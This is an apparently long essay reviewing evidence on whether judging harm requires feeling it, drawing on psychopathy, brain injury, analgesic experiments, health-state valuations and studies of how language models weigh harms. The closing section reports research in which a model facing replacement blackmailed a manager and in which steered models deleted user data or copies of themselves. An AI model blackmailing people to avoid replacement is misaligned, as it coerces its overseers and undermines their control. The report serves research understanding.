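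In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, Cardinale and Marsh (2015) found that psychopathic traits affected people's judgements about frightening others but hardly affected their judgements about injuring them. If psychopathic people feel little fear themselves, as some researchers believe, the acquaintance view would predict this. But people are also told far more often not to hit others than not to scare them, so those who rely on what they have been told would make the same mistake about frightening others.

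Researchers can also measure how much people value others' welfare by asking how much money they would give up so that a friend, an acquaintance or a stranger could have some. *Severity of Psychopathy in a Community-Recruited Sample is Indexed by Increased Social Discounting* reports that a more psychopathic group valued others' welfare 0.62 standard deviations less. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, income and intelligence.

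This is one of the clearest differences, but it concerns how people weigh others' interests against their own. Someone who cares half as much as they should about everyone else will give too little away, but may still compare two strangers' harms correctly, just as the judge chose the right ward when it halved every weight. It would be more useful to ask psychopathic people to choose between relieving one stranger's severe pain and several strangers' mild pain, when they have nothing to gain from the choice.

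### Frontal damage in adulthood

Some people begin to behave badly only after an injury to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient who could still access and reason with social knowledge, but who behaved so badly that they called the condition "acquired sociopathy". Roskies notes in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (2006) that such patients don't seem to have trouble telling moral wrongs from conventional ones.

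Their moral judgements aren't entirely normal, though. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave patients the kind of dilemmas that Cima's team later used. The patients judged impersonal harms much as other people did, but they were more willing to harm someone personally when this would greatly benefit others. According to *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, several other teams have found the same in people whose frontal lobes are affected by injury or dementia. The patients also sweat less than other people when facing these dilemmas, which suggests that the thought of harming someone upsets them less.

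Cima and colleagues suggest that emotion may affect how wrong an act seems, but not whether people judge it wrong. Suppose most people think that pushing a man to his death is as bad as letting six people die. They will refuse to push him to save five. If an injury makes the push seem half as bad to a patient, equal to letting three people die, the patient will push. The patient still knows that pushing people off bridges is bad, but gives it less weight. Whether this is an error depends on whether most people's reluctance to push is justified, which philosophers have debated for decades.

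*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of brain injury studies, concludes that patients typically respond normally to moral dilemmas unless they would have to cause serious bodily harm themselves. The judge's choice between the wards seems more like the cases in which they respond normally, because the judge doesn't have to injure anyone personally.

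The same review reports that frontal patients judge actions mainly by their outcomes and tend to neglect intentions. Psychopaths seem to do nearly the opposite when they excuse accidents, so reduced concern doesn't always lead people to give a victim's injury too little weight. It may also be a mistake to treat psychopathy as a milder form of frontal damage. Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024), in *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, reviewed the research on links between psychopathy and this part of the brain and mostly found none.

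### Whether moral beliefs have to motivate

These patients have become important in a debate about motivational internalism, the thesis that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral judgment and motivation* explains that other motives, such as self-interest, can still outweigh this motivation. If internalism is true, a judge that is no more inclined to call the anaesthetist than not to call can't sincerely believe that it ought to call. A judge that has aims but no feelings could still believe that it ought to, unless motivation requires feeling.

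*Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (Roskies 2003) presents internalists with a dilemma. They can weaken their thesis, for example by saying that moral judgements motivate people unless something goes wrong, but then it isn't very interesting. Or they can insist that moral judgements *always* motivate, in which case patients with frontal brain damage seem to be counterexamples. These patients reason normally about moral questions and give ordinary answers, but don't seem motivated to act on them. Roskies thinks the injury has cut the connection between their moral beliefs and the brain systems responsible for emotion and motivation, which would mean that the connection isn't a necessary one.

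Some internalists reply that the patients use moral words only in "inverted commas". On this view, a patient who says that it is wrong to sell human beings means only that other people call it "wrong". The philosopher Michael Cholbi replies instead that the patients may be reasoning from moral claims without believing them. Someone can work out that *if* enslaving people is wrong, then selling them is wrong, without having a view on slavery.

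Roskies replies to Cholbi that nobody could conclude "yes, it is wrong to sell people" from this conditional alone. They would also need to accept that enslaving people is wrong. Cholbi could say that the patients merely suppose this, but they had ordinary moral beliefs before they were injured, and no account of the injury suggests that it destroys earlier knowledge. It would be odd if the injury turned all their moral beliefs into suppositions with the same content. The patients also don't seem to be giving conventional answers to make a good impression, since they often behave inappropriately even during testing.

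Cholbi also argues that people characteristically act in line with their beliefs. Roskies replies that this claim either assumes internalism or allows for exceptions, in which case the patients could be exceptions.

These are strong reasons to think that the patients have moral beliefs, but it is less clear that they have no motivation to act on them. Someone who sweats little at the thought of harming people may still have some wish not to harm them. The patients also make bad decisions about their own lives, and we don't usually conclude that they no longer want their lives to go well. Similarly, they may want to do the right thing but fail to think ahead. So the evidence shows that people can keep their moral beliefs with much less motivation than usual, but it may not show that they can keep them with none.

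The reply about inverted commas is more plausible for psychopaths, who may never have had ordinary moral beliefs. It is also a more serious objection in the judge's case, because the judge learned everything it knows about harm from other people. But believing that something is wrong because people say so, as Eleanor does when she trusts her friend about meat, is different from reporting that they call it wrong. One test of which the judge is doing is whether it ever disagrees with most people. If it told donors that they were wrong to give more to one named child than to a group of eight, and could explain why, it would not just be reporting what people say.

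### Learning about harm without concern

People whose frontal lobes were injured in adulthood had years of normal feeling in which to learn about right and wrong. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* gives a theory of how feeling might help: a child who hits someone sees the victim's distress, finds it unpleasant, and comes to associate hitting with something bad. Children who aren't bothered by other people's distress would find this hard to learn.

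Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in early life seems to have worse effects than damage in adulthood. Roskies cites a 1999 study by Steven Anderson and colleagues as evidence that early damage prevents people from learning moral concepts. She concludes that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. She compares it with the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. Patients with damage to the hippocampus still remember much of what happened before their injury, and nobody doubts that they believe what they remember.

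This fits the acquaintance view well, because on that view past affect can be enough, but it is a problem for the description view. Children with early frontal damage presumably had parents and teachers who told them what was wrong and why, and this doesn't seem to have been enough.

But the damage may do more than dull children's feelings. According to the review of brain injuries, adults with frontal damage have trouble foreseeing the effects of their actions and taking account of anything they can't currently perceive, such as other people's intentions. A child with these problems but normal feelings might still struggle to learn from what people said. The judge could have no feelings and still be very good at foreseeing effects and taking account of things it can't currently perceive.

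Some people with psychopathic traits may catch up in moral reasoning as they get older. SPSP's *Do juvenile offenders have different morals?* reports that young offenders with these traits show a wider range of abnormalities in moral reasoning than adults do. Perhaps they learn over time, possibly by relying on what other people tell them, or perhaps they only get better at giving the answers people want to hear.

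Even if people who show little concern for harm learn that it matters from what others tell them, they have an advantage over a being to which nothing matters. A boy who doesn't care when he hurts his sister still cares when she hurts him, so he only has to accept that her pain is bad too.

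## Experiments and surveys comparing felt with described harm

People with psychopathy or brain injuries differ from others in many ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in their judgements comes from what they feel. Researchers can get clearer evidence by changing what ordinary people feel and then asking them about the same harms.

### Painkillers and other people's pain

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) persuaded 49 of 102 volunteers that an inert pill would relieve pain. All the volunteers then received electric shocks and watched another person receive them. Those who had taken the pill rated their own pain 0.79 standard deviations lower than the others did. They also rated the other person's pain 0.52 standard deviations lower and found it 0.44 standard deviations less unpleasant to watch. A difference of 0.52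 means that a randomly chosen volunteer without the pill would rate the other person's pain higher than a randomly chosen volunteer with the pill about 64% of the time.

In a second experiment, 50 volunteers took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural opioids. Those who took naltrexone rated their own pain 0.62 higher and the other person's pain 0.70 higher than the others did. Rütgen and colleagues conclude that empathy for pain may depend on the same processes as our own pain.

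A simpler explanation, though, is that volunteers whose own shocks hardly hurt may have concluded that the shocks were weak. They knew that the pill could not affect the other person's pain, but they may not have allowed for this enough. If so, they were using their own pain as a standard, and the researchers had altered that standard without the volunteers noticing. The judge has no such standard, so it could not be misled in this way.

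The effect on ratings has also been hard to reproduce. In *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain*, Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues (2022), from the same Vienna laboratory, tested 90 people. The fake painkiller again reduced participants' own pain but hardly changed their ratings of the other person's pain or of how unpleasant they found it to watch (effects between 0.04 and 0.15).

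The pill made participants slightly less helpful. Participants could squeeze a handgrip to spare another person one to five of six painful shocks. Those who had taken the pill helped less often when they could prevent only one shock, but about as often as the others when they could prevent more. People who found the other person's pain more unpleasant to watch also tended to help more often (a correlation of 0.22), but people who rated that pain as more intense did not (0.01). So feeling may matter more for acting on someone's pain than for recognising it. This is weak evidence, because Hartmann and colleagues had not planned to test these correlations and did not correct for testing several.

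Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026), in *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, gave 35 people naltrexone without any fake painkiller, and told them that the pills would improve their brain scans. The researchers expected the drug to make the shocks hurt more, but people rated their own pain 0.43 standard deviations lower. They also rated seeing someone else in pain 0.36 standard deviations less unpleasant, but their ratings of that person's pain did not change significantly. These results are hard to interpret because the study was small and the drug did the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Braunstein and colleagues also note that all the earlier placebo studies came from their own laboratory and that other laboratories have yet to replicate them.

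Even a reliable effect would not show who was more accurate. In both of these later studies, the other "participant" worked for the researchers and only pretended to be in pain, so there was no real pain to compare the ratings with.

Real painkillers may also make people less empathetic. Mischkowski and colleagues gave 80 students, and later another 114, either 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo. The students read about people who had, for example, cut a finger or lost their father. Across both experiments, students who took the drug felt less distress, by 0.47 standard deviations, and less concern, by 0.45. Their estimates of other people's pain were lower by only 0.23. In the second experiment, the drug did not detectably change their estimates of the pain of people in the stories, but it did lower their estimates of how much a blast of noise would hurt another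 student.

That second experiment fits Danziger's finding that people born unable to feel pain rated described injuries normally but underestimated injuries they saw on video. Readers may need to feel less to judge an injury when the description already makes clear how bad it is. However, the drug did lower estimates of physical pain in the first experiment, which used the same stories.

In *A pill as a quick solution* (2023), Banwinkler, Rütgen and colleagues surveyed 940 people and found that those who took painkillers more often were no less empathetic or helpful. But most respondents took painkillers less than once a week, and a dose of acetaminophen leaves the body within about a day. Banwinkler and colleagues also mention evidence that the drug weakens responses to pleasant pictures and to other people's happiness, so it may dull feelings in general.

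### Judging a harm while feeling a little of it

Other experiments add a feeling instead of removing one. In *What Constitutes Torture?* (2011), Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein report four experiments on interrogation practices. People feeling a mild version of the pain a practice causes were more likely than people not in pain to call the practice torture or unethical. For example, someone shivering might be more likely to condemn leaving a prisoner in a cold cell.

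People in pain may overestimate how much the practice hurts, people not in pain may underestimate it, or both. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015), in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care*, cite the torture experiments as evidence of an "empathy gap", in which people underestimate the power of emotional or bodily states they aren't in. This is plausible, since it is hard to imagine being very cold while sitting in a warm room. But whether a practice is torture also depends on how much pain is too much, and two people who agree on how much it hurts could still disagree about that.

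The effect could also distort choices between harms, because it is specific to the pain people are feeling. Suppose a nurse must send an anaesthetist either to a ward with four backache patients or to a ward with one burn patient. If each backache has a weight of 2 and the burn pain has a weight of 10, the anaesthetist should go to the burn ward, because 10 is more than 8. If being in pain made the nurse give every harm 50% more weight, she would still choose correctly. But if she has a bad back and gives each backache a weight of 3, while still giving the burn pain 10, she will compare 12 with 10 and choose the wrong ward.

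### People who have been through it themselves

Ruttan and colleagues found that people who have come through a hardship can be less understanding of others going through it than people who have never faced it. We might expect the opposite if feeling a harm made people better judges of it.

Their first study took place at a polar plunge, an event at which people jump into icy water. The researchers asked 54 participants, randomly assigned to answer before or after their own plunge, about a man named Pat who came to take part but gave up because of the cold. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion for Pat averaged 4.60 among those who had not yet jumped and 3.54 among those who had. Contempt for him averaged 1.90 in the first group and 2.98 in the second.

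Those who had jumped may simply have learned that the water was less unpleasant than people had feared. To test this, Ruttan and colleagues had students judge an employee who had been too tired to finish an exhausting memory test. Students who were in the middle of the same test rated the employee's competence at 54 out of 100, those who had never taken it at 47, and those who had finished it a week earlier at 42. Students in the middle of the test and those who had finished it had both experienced it, so knowing what it was like doesn't explain why their ratings differed.

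Another study asked 227 Americans about a man who began selling drugs after failing to find a job.

| Experience of unemployment | Compassion for the man (1–7) | How hard unemployment is to overcome (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed now | 5.15 | 5.48 |
| Never unemployed | 4.78 | 5.01 |
| Unemployed in the past | 4.36 | 4.60 |

Ruttan and colleagues think that people can't easily recall how bad a past hardship felt but do remember getting through it, so it seems easier than it was. However, this study did not assign people to groups at random, so those who have found work may include more people for whom finding it really was easier.

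In a study of bullying, participants who had been bullied felt less compassion than others for a bullied boy who turned violent, but slightly more for one who went on enduring it. They seem to have been harder on people who failed to cope, and that harshness is partly a matter of blame. Someone can fully appreciate how bad bullying is and still think that nobody should respond to it by injuring bystanders.

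Most people do not expect this harshness. When Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 people which of two teachers would punish the violent boy more leniently, 99 chose the teacher who had been bullied at school.

These results count against the view that having once felt a harm is enough to judge it well. A defender of the acquaintance view can reply that past feeling is necessary but not sufficient, or that it helps people grasp the harm without showing them how much weight to give it. But then we can't assume that a former burns patient would weigh burn pain better than someone who has only read about it.

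### The time trade-off

Health services need numbers for how bad conditions are to decide which treatments to pay for. One method of getting them is the time trade-off. An interviewer might ask someone to imagine living ten more years with a colostomy, in which waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. The interviewer offers a shorter life in full health and changes its length until the person finds the two options equally good. If that length is eight years, life with a colostomy has a value of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health. Each year with a colostomy then counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year.

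*Utilities Measured by Rating Scale, Time Trade-off, and Standard Gamble* (Morimoto and Fukui, 2007) reviewed 164 articles from 1966 to 1999 and found that the time trade-off was the most common method. Other researchers asked people to mark a point on a scale, or to say what risk of death they would accept for a cure. The articles contained 907 values for chronic conditions but only 86 for acute ones, so the judge would have had trouble finding a value for a single night of burn pain.

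Interviewers can put these questions to patients who have a condition or to people who know it only from a description. *Decision-making strategies* gives figures for dialysis and colostomies. In *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease*, about 200 patients with Crohn's disease (which inflames the bowel) and 221 members of the public used the time trade-off to value the same four descriptions. Some included fistulas, which are abnormal channels between the bowel and the skin.

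| Condition | Value given by patients | Value given by people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Colostomy | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Severe Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Severe Crohn's disease | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Mild Crohn's disease with fistulas | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Mild Crohn's disease | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Patients generally give their conditions higher values than other people do, and *Influence of response shift and disposition on patient-reported outcomes* mentions signs that the gap is larger for worse conditions, as it is for Crohn's disease. This gap can change which patients a health service should help. Suppose the service can spare one person a year of dialysis or four people a year each with a colostomy. By patients' values, the losses are 0.44 for the dialysis and 4 × 0.08 = 0.32 for the colostomies, so preventing the dialysis does more good. By other people's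 values, the losses are 0.61 and 4 × 0.20 = 0.80, so preventing the colostomies does more good. The figures for the two conditions come from separate studies, so this comparison is only an illustration.

In that example, the patients' values give relatively more weight to the more serious condition than the public's do, but with Crohn's disease they give it relatively less. Three cases of mild disease are worse than one severe case with fistulas by the patients' values (3 × 0.13 = 0.39, against 0.31), but less bad by the public's (3 × 0.12 = 0.36, against 0.41). So we can't correct the public's values just by shrinking every loss by the same proportion.

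### Why patients and the public disagree

One explanation is that patients adapt. They learn to manage a colostomy and find new things to enjoy, and healthy people fail to predict this. *Decision-making strategies* reports that the gap shrank when researchers asked people to think about how they might adapt to an illness or disability. If this is the whole explanation, patients are right about what living with the condition is usually like, though the public may be right about the first few months. Some patients may also adapt by giving up things they cared about. A keen swimmer who stops swimming after the operation may not miss it five years later, but she may still have lost something.

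The public may also think too narrowly about what patients lose. Someone who reads about a colostomy thinks about the bag, but people who have one spend most of the day thinking about other things. Even medical professionals can focus on the wrong problems. *Patient and healthcare professional perceptions of colostomy-related problems* describes a survey that asked 156 surgeons, nurses, trainees and medical students to choose the seven problems that most reduce patients' quality of life. Nearly 80% chose how often patients have to change the bag, which is not one of the seven problems in a score developed from patients' answers. Only 30% chose the consistency of stools, which is part of that score. If this explanation is right, the public is wrong, but better descriptions could correct the mistake. The judge could learn more from the patients' answers than from the professionals' guesses.

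Patients and the public may also partly agree but use the scale differently. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* describes a hypothetical patient, Bill, who has had a prostate operation. He rates his health at 5 out of 10 and says that six months ago it was a 9. He thinks he called it only a 6 at the time because he did not yet know how bad symptoms could get, but his doctor's notes show that he called it a 3. Since Bill now knows about worse symptoms, a 5 no longer means to him what it did before. If patients and the public differ in this way, they can give different numbers without disagreeing about how bad the condition is, and neither has to be wrong.

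The time trade-off avoids part of this problem, because a year means the same to everyone. But people may differ in how willing they are to give up years of life. In the Crohn's study, 30% of patients would not give up any time to avoid severe disease, compared with 10% of the public. It seems unlikely that severe disease does so many patients no harm, so perhaps some of them refuse to trade away any of their life.

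Finally, people may misremember how they felt, as Bill did when he forgot how anxious he was before the operation. *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation of colorectal cancer* reports that patients who had had their colostomies reversed valued life with a colostomy 0.20 lower than current patients did. If the former patients had adapted to living with a colostomy, they seem to have forgotten how well they had adapted.

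Other patients also seem to remember their past health as worse than it was. *A comparison of conventional and retrospective measures of change in symptoms* found that after hernia or gall bladder operations, people tended to remember their earlier symptoms as worse than they had reported at the time. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* followed 44 patients with spinal cord injuries. At the second of three interviews, they expected their health to improve by 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the third, their ratings had fallen by 0.02, but they remembered a small improvement. Either they had forgotten how they felt before or, like Bill, they had started using the scale differently.

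If memory is the problem, we should trust current patients over former ones, at least about what the condition is like to live with. But while the former colostomy patients seem to remember their condition as worse than it was, Ruttan's participants seem to remember hardships as easier than they were. Perhaps people play down troubles they overcame by their own efforts, but not those a surgeon removed. It's also possible that the former patients had always disliked their colostomies more than the current patients do.

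These explanations are compatible, and each is probably partly right. They make it hard to defend always trusting either the patients or the public. Most national guidelines on which treatments to fund use the public's values, for reasons of democratic legitimacy. Legitimacy is a reason to let the public decide, but not a reason to think that its values are more accurate.

### The Global Burden of Disease study

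The largest project of this kind is the Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how much healthy life people around the world lose to each disease and injury. It gives every condition a disability weight from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss equivalent to death. If five people each live for a year with a condition weighted 0.2, they lose a total of one year of healthy life. The study adds these losses to the years people lose by dying early.

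For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people in several countries and online. They briefly described two people with different health problems in everyday language and asked which was healthier. If almost everyone chooses the same person, the problems probably differ a lot in severity, and if opinions are evenly split, they are probably about equally severe. To turn these comparisons into weights between 0 and 1, the researchers also asked some people to compare preventing deaths with preventing a larger number of illnesses.

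This resembles what the judge does, since people assess a condition from a short description and most of them have never had it. But the answers depend heavily on the description. When researchers later reworded the descriptions of severe hearing loss and spinal cord injury, the weights rose sharply. Critics also object to using one weight for the whole world, because being blind may be much worse in a place with no support for blind people. And someone can be less healthy than another person without being worse off. The researchers deliberately asked about health rather than welfare, but the judge needs to know how bad a condition is for the person who has it.

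### When nobody can check the answer

Researchers can check some beliefs about harm. If healthy people predict that colostomy patients will be miserable after a year, researchers can ask patients how they feel at random moments during the day. The answers could show whether the public is wrong about adaptation, or whether former patients misremember. But they would not tell us how many years with a colostomy are as bad as one year of dialysis, and no further measurement would settle this.

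Without such a measure, we can learn something when a feeling changes a judgement. If people call a practice torture when they are cold but not when they are warm, and the practice hasn't changed, at least one of their judgements is wrong. So they have a reason to be less confident in both. They don't necessarily have to settle on something in between, since one of the judgements may be exactly right.

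We can also conclude that people use their feelings to judge harm, but not that they have to. A cook with a blocked nose may oversalt the soup because cooks normally season by taste, but someone who can't taste anything might still get it right by weighing the salt and following a recipe. The recipe must come from someone who can taste, though, and a judge without feelings likewise needs people who have felt the harms it reads about.

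The judge does have the advantage that its verdicts won't depend on whether it is cold, has just taken a painkiller or is proud of having got through something similar. But a table of weights can be consistently wrong. The judge also has to decide whose table to use, as would an AI system asked to estimate such weights. If it follows the patients, it will prevent one year of dialysis rather than four years with colostomies, and if it follows people without these conditions, it will do the opposite.

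## How AI systems trained on human testimony weigh harms

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, resemble the judge more closely than any group of patients does. They learned to describe burns and backaches almost entirely from human writing. Researchers can also question them thousands of times and partly see what goes on inside them.

### How a language model learns about harm

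Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic, points out that predicting people's words often requires working out what they feel, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. In the second stage, developers train the model to act as a helpful assistant, often using people's verdicts on its answers or written principles for how it should behave. A burn patient's memoir in the first-stage text is testimony in the ordinary sense. A rater's verdict is testimony too, but it resembles what Eleanor heard from her friend, because the rater can mark an answer as harmful without explaining why. The first-stage text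 also includes novels, advertisements and lies, and training on it rewards the model for predicting a false report just as much as a true one.

### What models can tell us about the senses

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) imagine an expedition trying to learn what a planet's inhabitants perceived when all they left behind is a huge archive of text. To test how much human writing reveals, they asked three of OpenAI's GPT models how similar various pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are, giving the models only written labels, such as the code that tells a computer which colour to display. They compared the answers with data from people who had seen the colours, heard the sounds or tasted the flavours.

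The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, which is what makes a violin sound different from a flute playing the same note. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, since two halves of the human group correlated with each other at only 0.46. The models may have done well on pitch, loudness and colour partly because these have standard numerical measures, so a model can tell from the numbers alone that two shades are close. Pain has no such measure and is probably more like taste, where the models had little information beyond names.

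In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,400 words. Some scales covered qualities such as how good or exciting a thing is, and others covered how much people experience it through each sense or by moving each part of the body. The table counts the comparisons in which Xu and colleagues found no sign that a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

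| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not tied to the senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

These models are now several generations old. All of their successes on the senses and movement came from GPT-4. On the scale closest to pain, which covers sensations inside the body, GPT-3.5's agreement with individual people was 1.84 standard deviations lower than people's agreement with each other, while GPT-4's was only 0.11 lower. Even GPT-3.5 did well at rating whether things are good or bad, with its average ratings correlating with people's at 0.90. This is roughly what we would expect if the description view were right, because the models learned what people consider bad more easily than how people experience it.

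The evidence is mixed on whether learning from pictures, which is something like having a sense, teaches a model what words leave out. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had learned from pictures as well as text, improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales connected with vision. But Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved no more on colour than on pitch, which pictures can't teach. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports that learning from pictures did not bring the ratings of a later model, GPT-4o, closer to people's.

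More testimony helps. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained the small model GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of how they experience things through the senses and movement. The correlation between which words the model treated as similar and which words people did rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, and although those ratings covered only the senses, they also improved the model's answers about movement. But training the model to answer questions about the senses improved its ratings much less. So a judge that could answer any question about burn pain might still need separate training in weighing it, and someone would have to tell it which weights were correct.

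### Knowing about feelings but not mentioning them

A model can also know about feelings without bringing them up. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice". People often mention emotions and other inner states. The models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, mentioned them much less and relied more on associations between words. The highest correlation between a model's pattern of answers and people's was 0.37, whereas the correlation between two groups of people would be about 0.97.

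The models did far better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them directly to rate how strongly 751 nouns were connected with emotion, morality, touch and so on. The best model's agreement with people was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people. Larger models came closer to people in these ratings, but not reliably in the lists. This difference between ratings and lists resembles the finding that blind people who knew the colours of fruit didn't use colour to sort it.

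A model planning a hospital ward's timetable might schedule two dressing changes an hour apart because this suits the staff, even though it would describe each change as agonising if asked. The experiment suggests that asking a model how bad something is may not be enough to find out whether it will take that into account. It doesn't show that models make mistakes like the one in the timetable, because leaving feelings out of a list of associations harms nobody.

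### Choosing between lives and between harms

Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, come closer to testing how a model weighs harms. They showed GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4's choices predicted a person's choices better than another person's choices did. The model also valued several features of a life much as people did.

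A model can beat another person at such predictions simply by picking what most people prefer. If 70% of people prefer one life, a model that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The majority may also be wrong. When patients and the public disagree about dialysis and colostomies, a model that has learned the preferences of Americans in general would probably give the public's answer.

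The life stories are also about what someone would want for themselves, whereas the judge has to compare harms to different people. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* likewise has GPT-4 predict which of two treatments simulated cancer patients would choose for themselves. The treatments differ in expected survival, health limitations and cost. A model that did this well would know what each patient cares about, but it might not know whose treatment a hospital should pay for.

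Models seem to choose easily between harms when one is obviously worse. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) gave Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 32B a choice of two buttons. One would delete a user's poems and the photos of their children, and the other would delete their spam folder. In its normal state, the model never chose to delete the photos.

A model could get this right without being able to tell how much worse it is to lose the photos. To find out whether a model correctly weighs a night of burn pain against a night of backache, researchers could ask it where to send an anaesthetist, adding backache patients one at a time until it chose them over the burn patient. They could then reword the question, and change which ward the anaesthetist starts on in case the model tends to leave things as they are. A model that switched at four patients in one version and at nine in another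 would not have settled weights, however sensibly it wrote about each harm.

### Whether anything matters to a language model

The judge we have imagined feels nothing, has no aims and has nothing to lose. It isn't obvious that language models are like this.

AI systems trained on human testimony seem to have something like aims. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and gave each activity a score that works like a chess rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. These preferences concern what happens to other people, so they resemble caring more than Radioman's urge to turn on radios does.

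Sofroniew and colleagues also found internal states connected with these preferences. As a model reads, it turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers. The researchers had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, and averaged the numbers to find a pattern for each emotion. In one test, a cheerful user writes that they have taken Tylenol (paracetamol), their pain has gone, and they would like more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000, the "terrified" pattern became stronger, though the user sounded just as happy.

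Researchers can add such a pattern to a model's processing, which they call steering. Adding the "blissful" pattern while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. In another experiment, an earlier version of the model played an assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the manager responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the manager 22% of the time. Steering with "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering with "calm" made it rarer.

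Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" because they influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do, but stress that this does not imply that Claude feels anything. The patterns follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, even if it belongs to a fictional character. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting mood of Claude's own, so Claude may be keeping track of emotions as a novelist does for characters, rather than being in a mood itself.

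Others doubt that even "functional emotion" is the right description. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that an animal's emotions reorganise its attention, motivation and decision speed, whereas Claude's patterns only adjust what it writes. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) concludes that the evidence concerns concepts of emotions rather than complete artificial emotions.

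*World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that much simpler methods, which record only which words tend to appear together, can also identify an emotion that a text never names. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife and is facing arrest contains many words that often appear near "desperate". The steering experiments are better evidence than emotion detection that the patterns affect what Claude does, though steering may just make Claude write as a desperate character would.

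In each of 25 models from several companies, Tagliabue and colleagues found a pattern that distinguished sentences about physical, social and other pain from sentences about fear, anger and harmless sensations. They then measured it in 420 short conversations. It was stronger than average when users insulted the model, rejected its work or tried to make it doubt itself (+0.43 standard deviations), and weaker than average when users described their own suffering (−0.60). The patterns for fear and negative emotion were weaker than average in the first group of conversations and stronger in the second.

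This is some evidence that the pattern represents harm to the model rather than pain in general. Word statistics alone did not reproduce the difference. But insults and grief differ in more than who suffers, so Tagliabue and colleagues rewrote some insults so that users aimed them at themselves. The pattern's rise above its level in neutral conversations then shrank by about half, which suggests that the pattern depends on who is insulted, though it may also depend on the wording.

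They also steered three Qwen models with the pain pattern and offered them pairs of buttons. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose the first option in each pair.

| First option, and the alternative | No steering | Random pattern | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
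| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete every copy of itself, or do nothing | 5% | 21% | 9% | 58% | 75% |
| Send a false answer, or the accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The steered model chose the harmful buttons even when they promised no relief, so the desire to escape pain, which sometimes leads people to harm others, doesn't explain the results. When one button offered relief from pain with no drawback and the other did nothing, the model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. When researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, it often named the harmful one in answer to both questions. Tagliabue and colleagues compare this with animals that stop trying to escape a pain they can't avoid, but they accept that steering may just overload the model's decision-making. The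 effect also appeared only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

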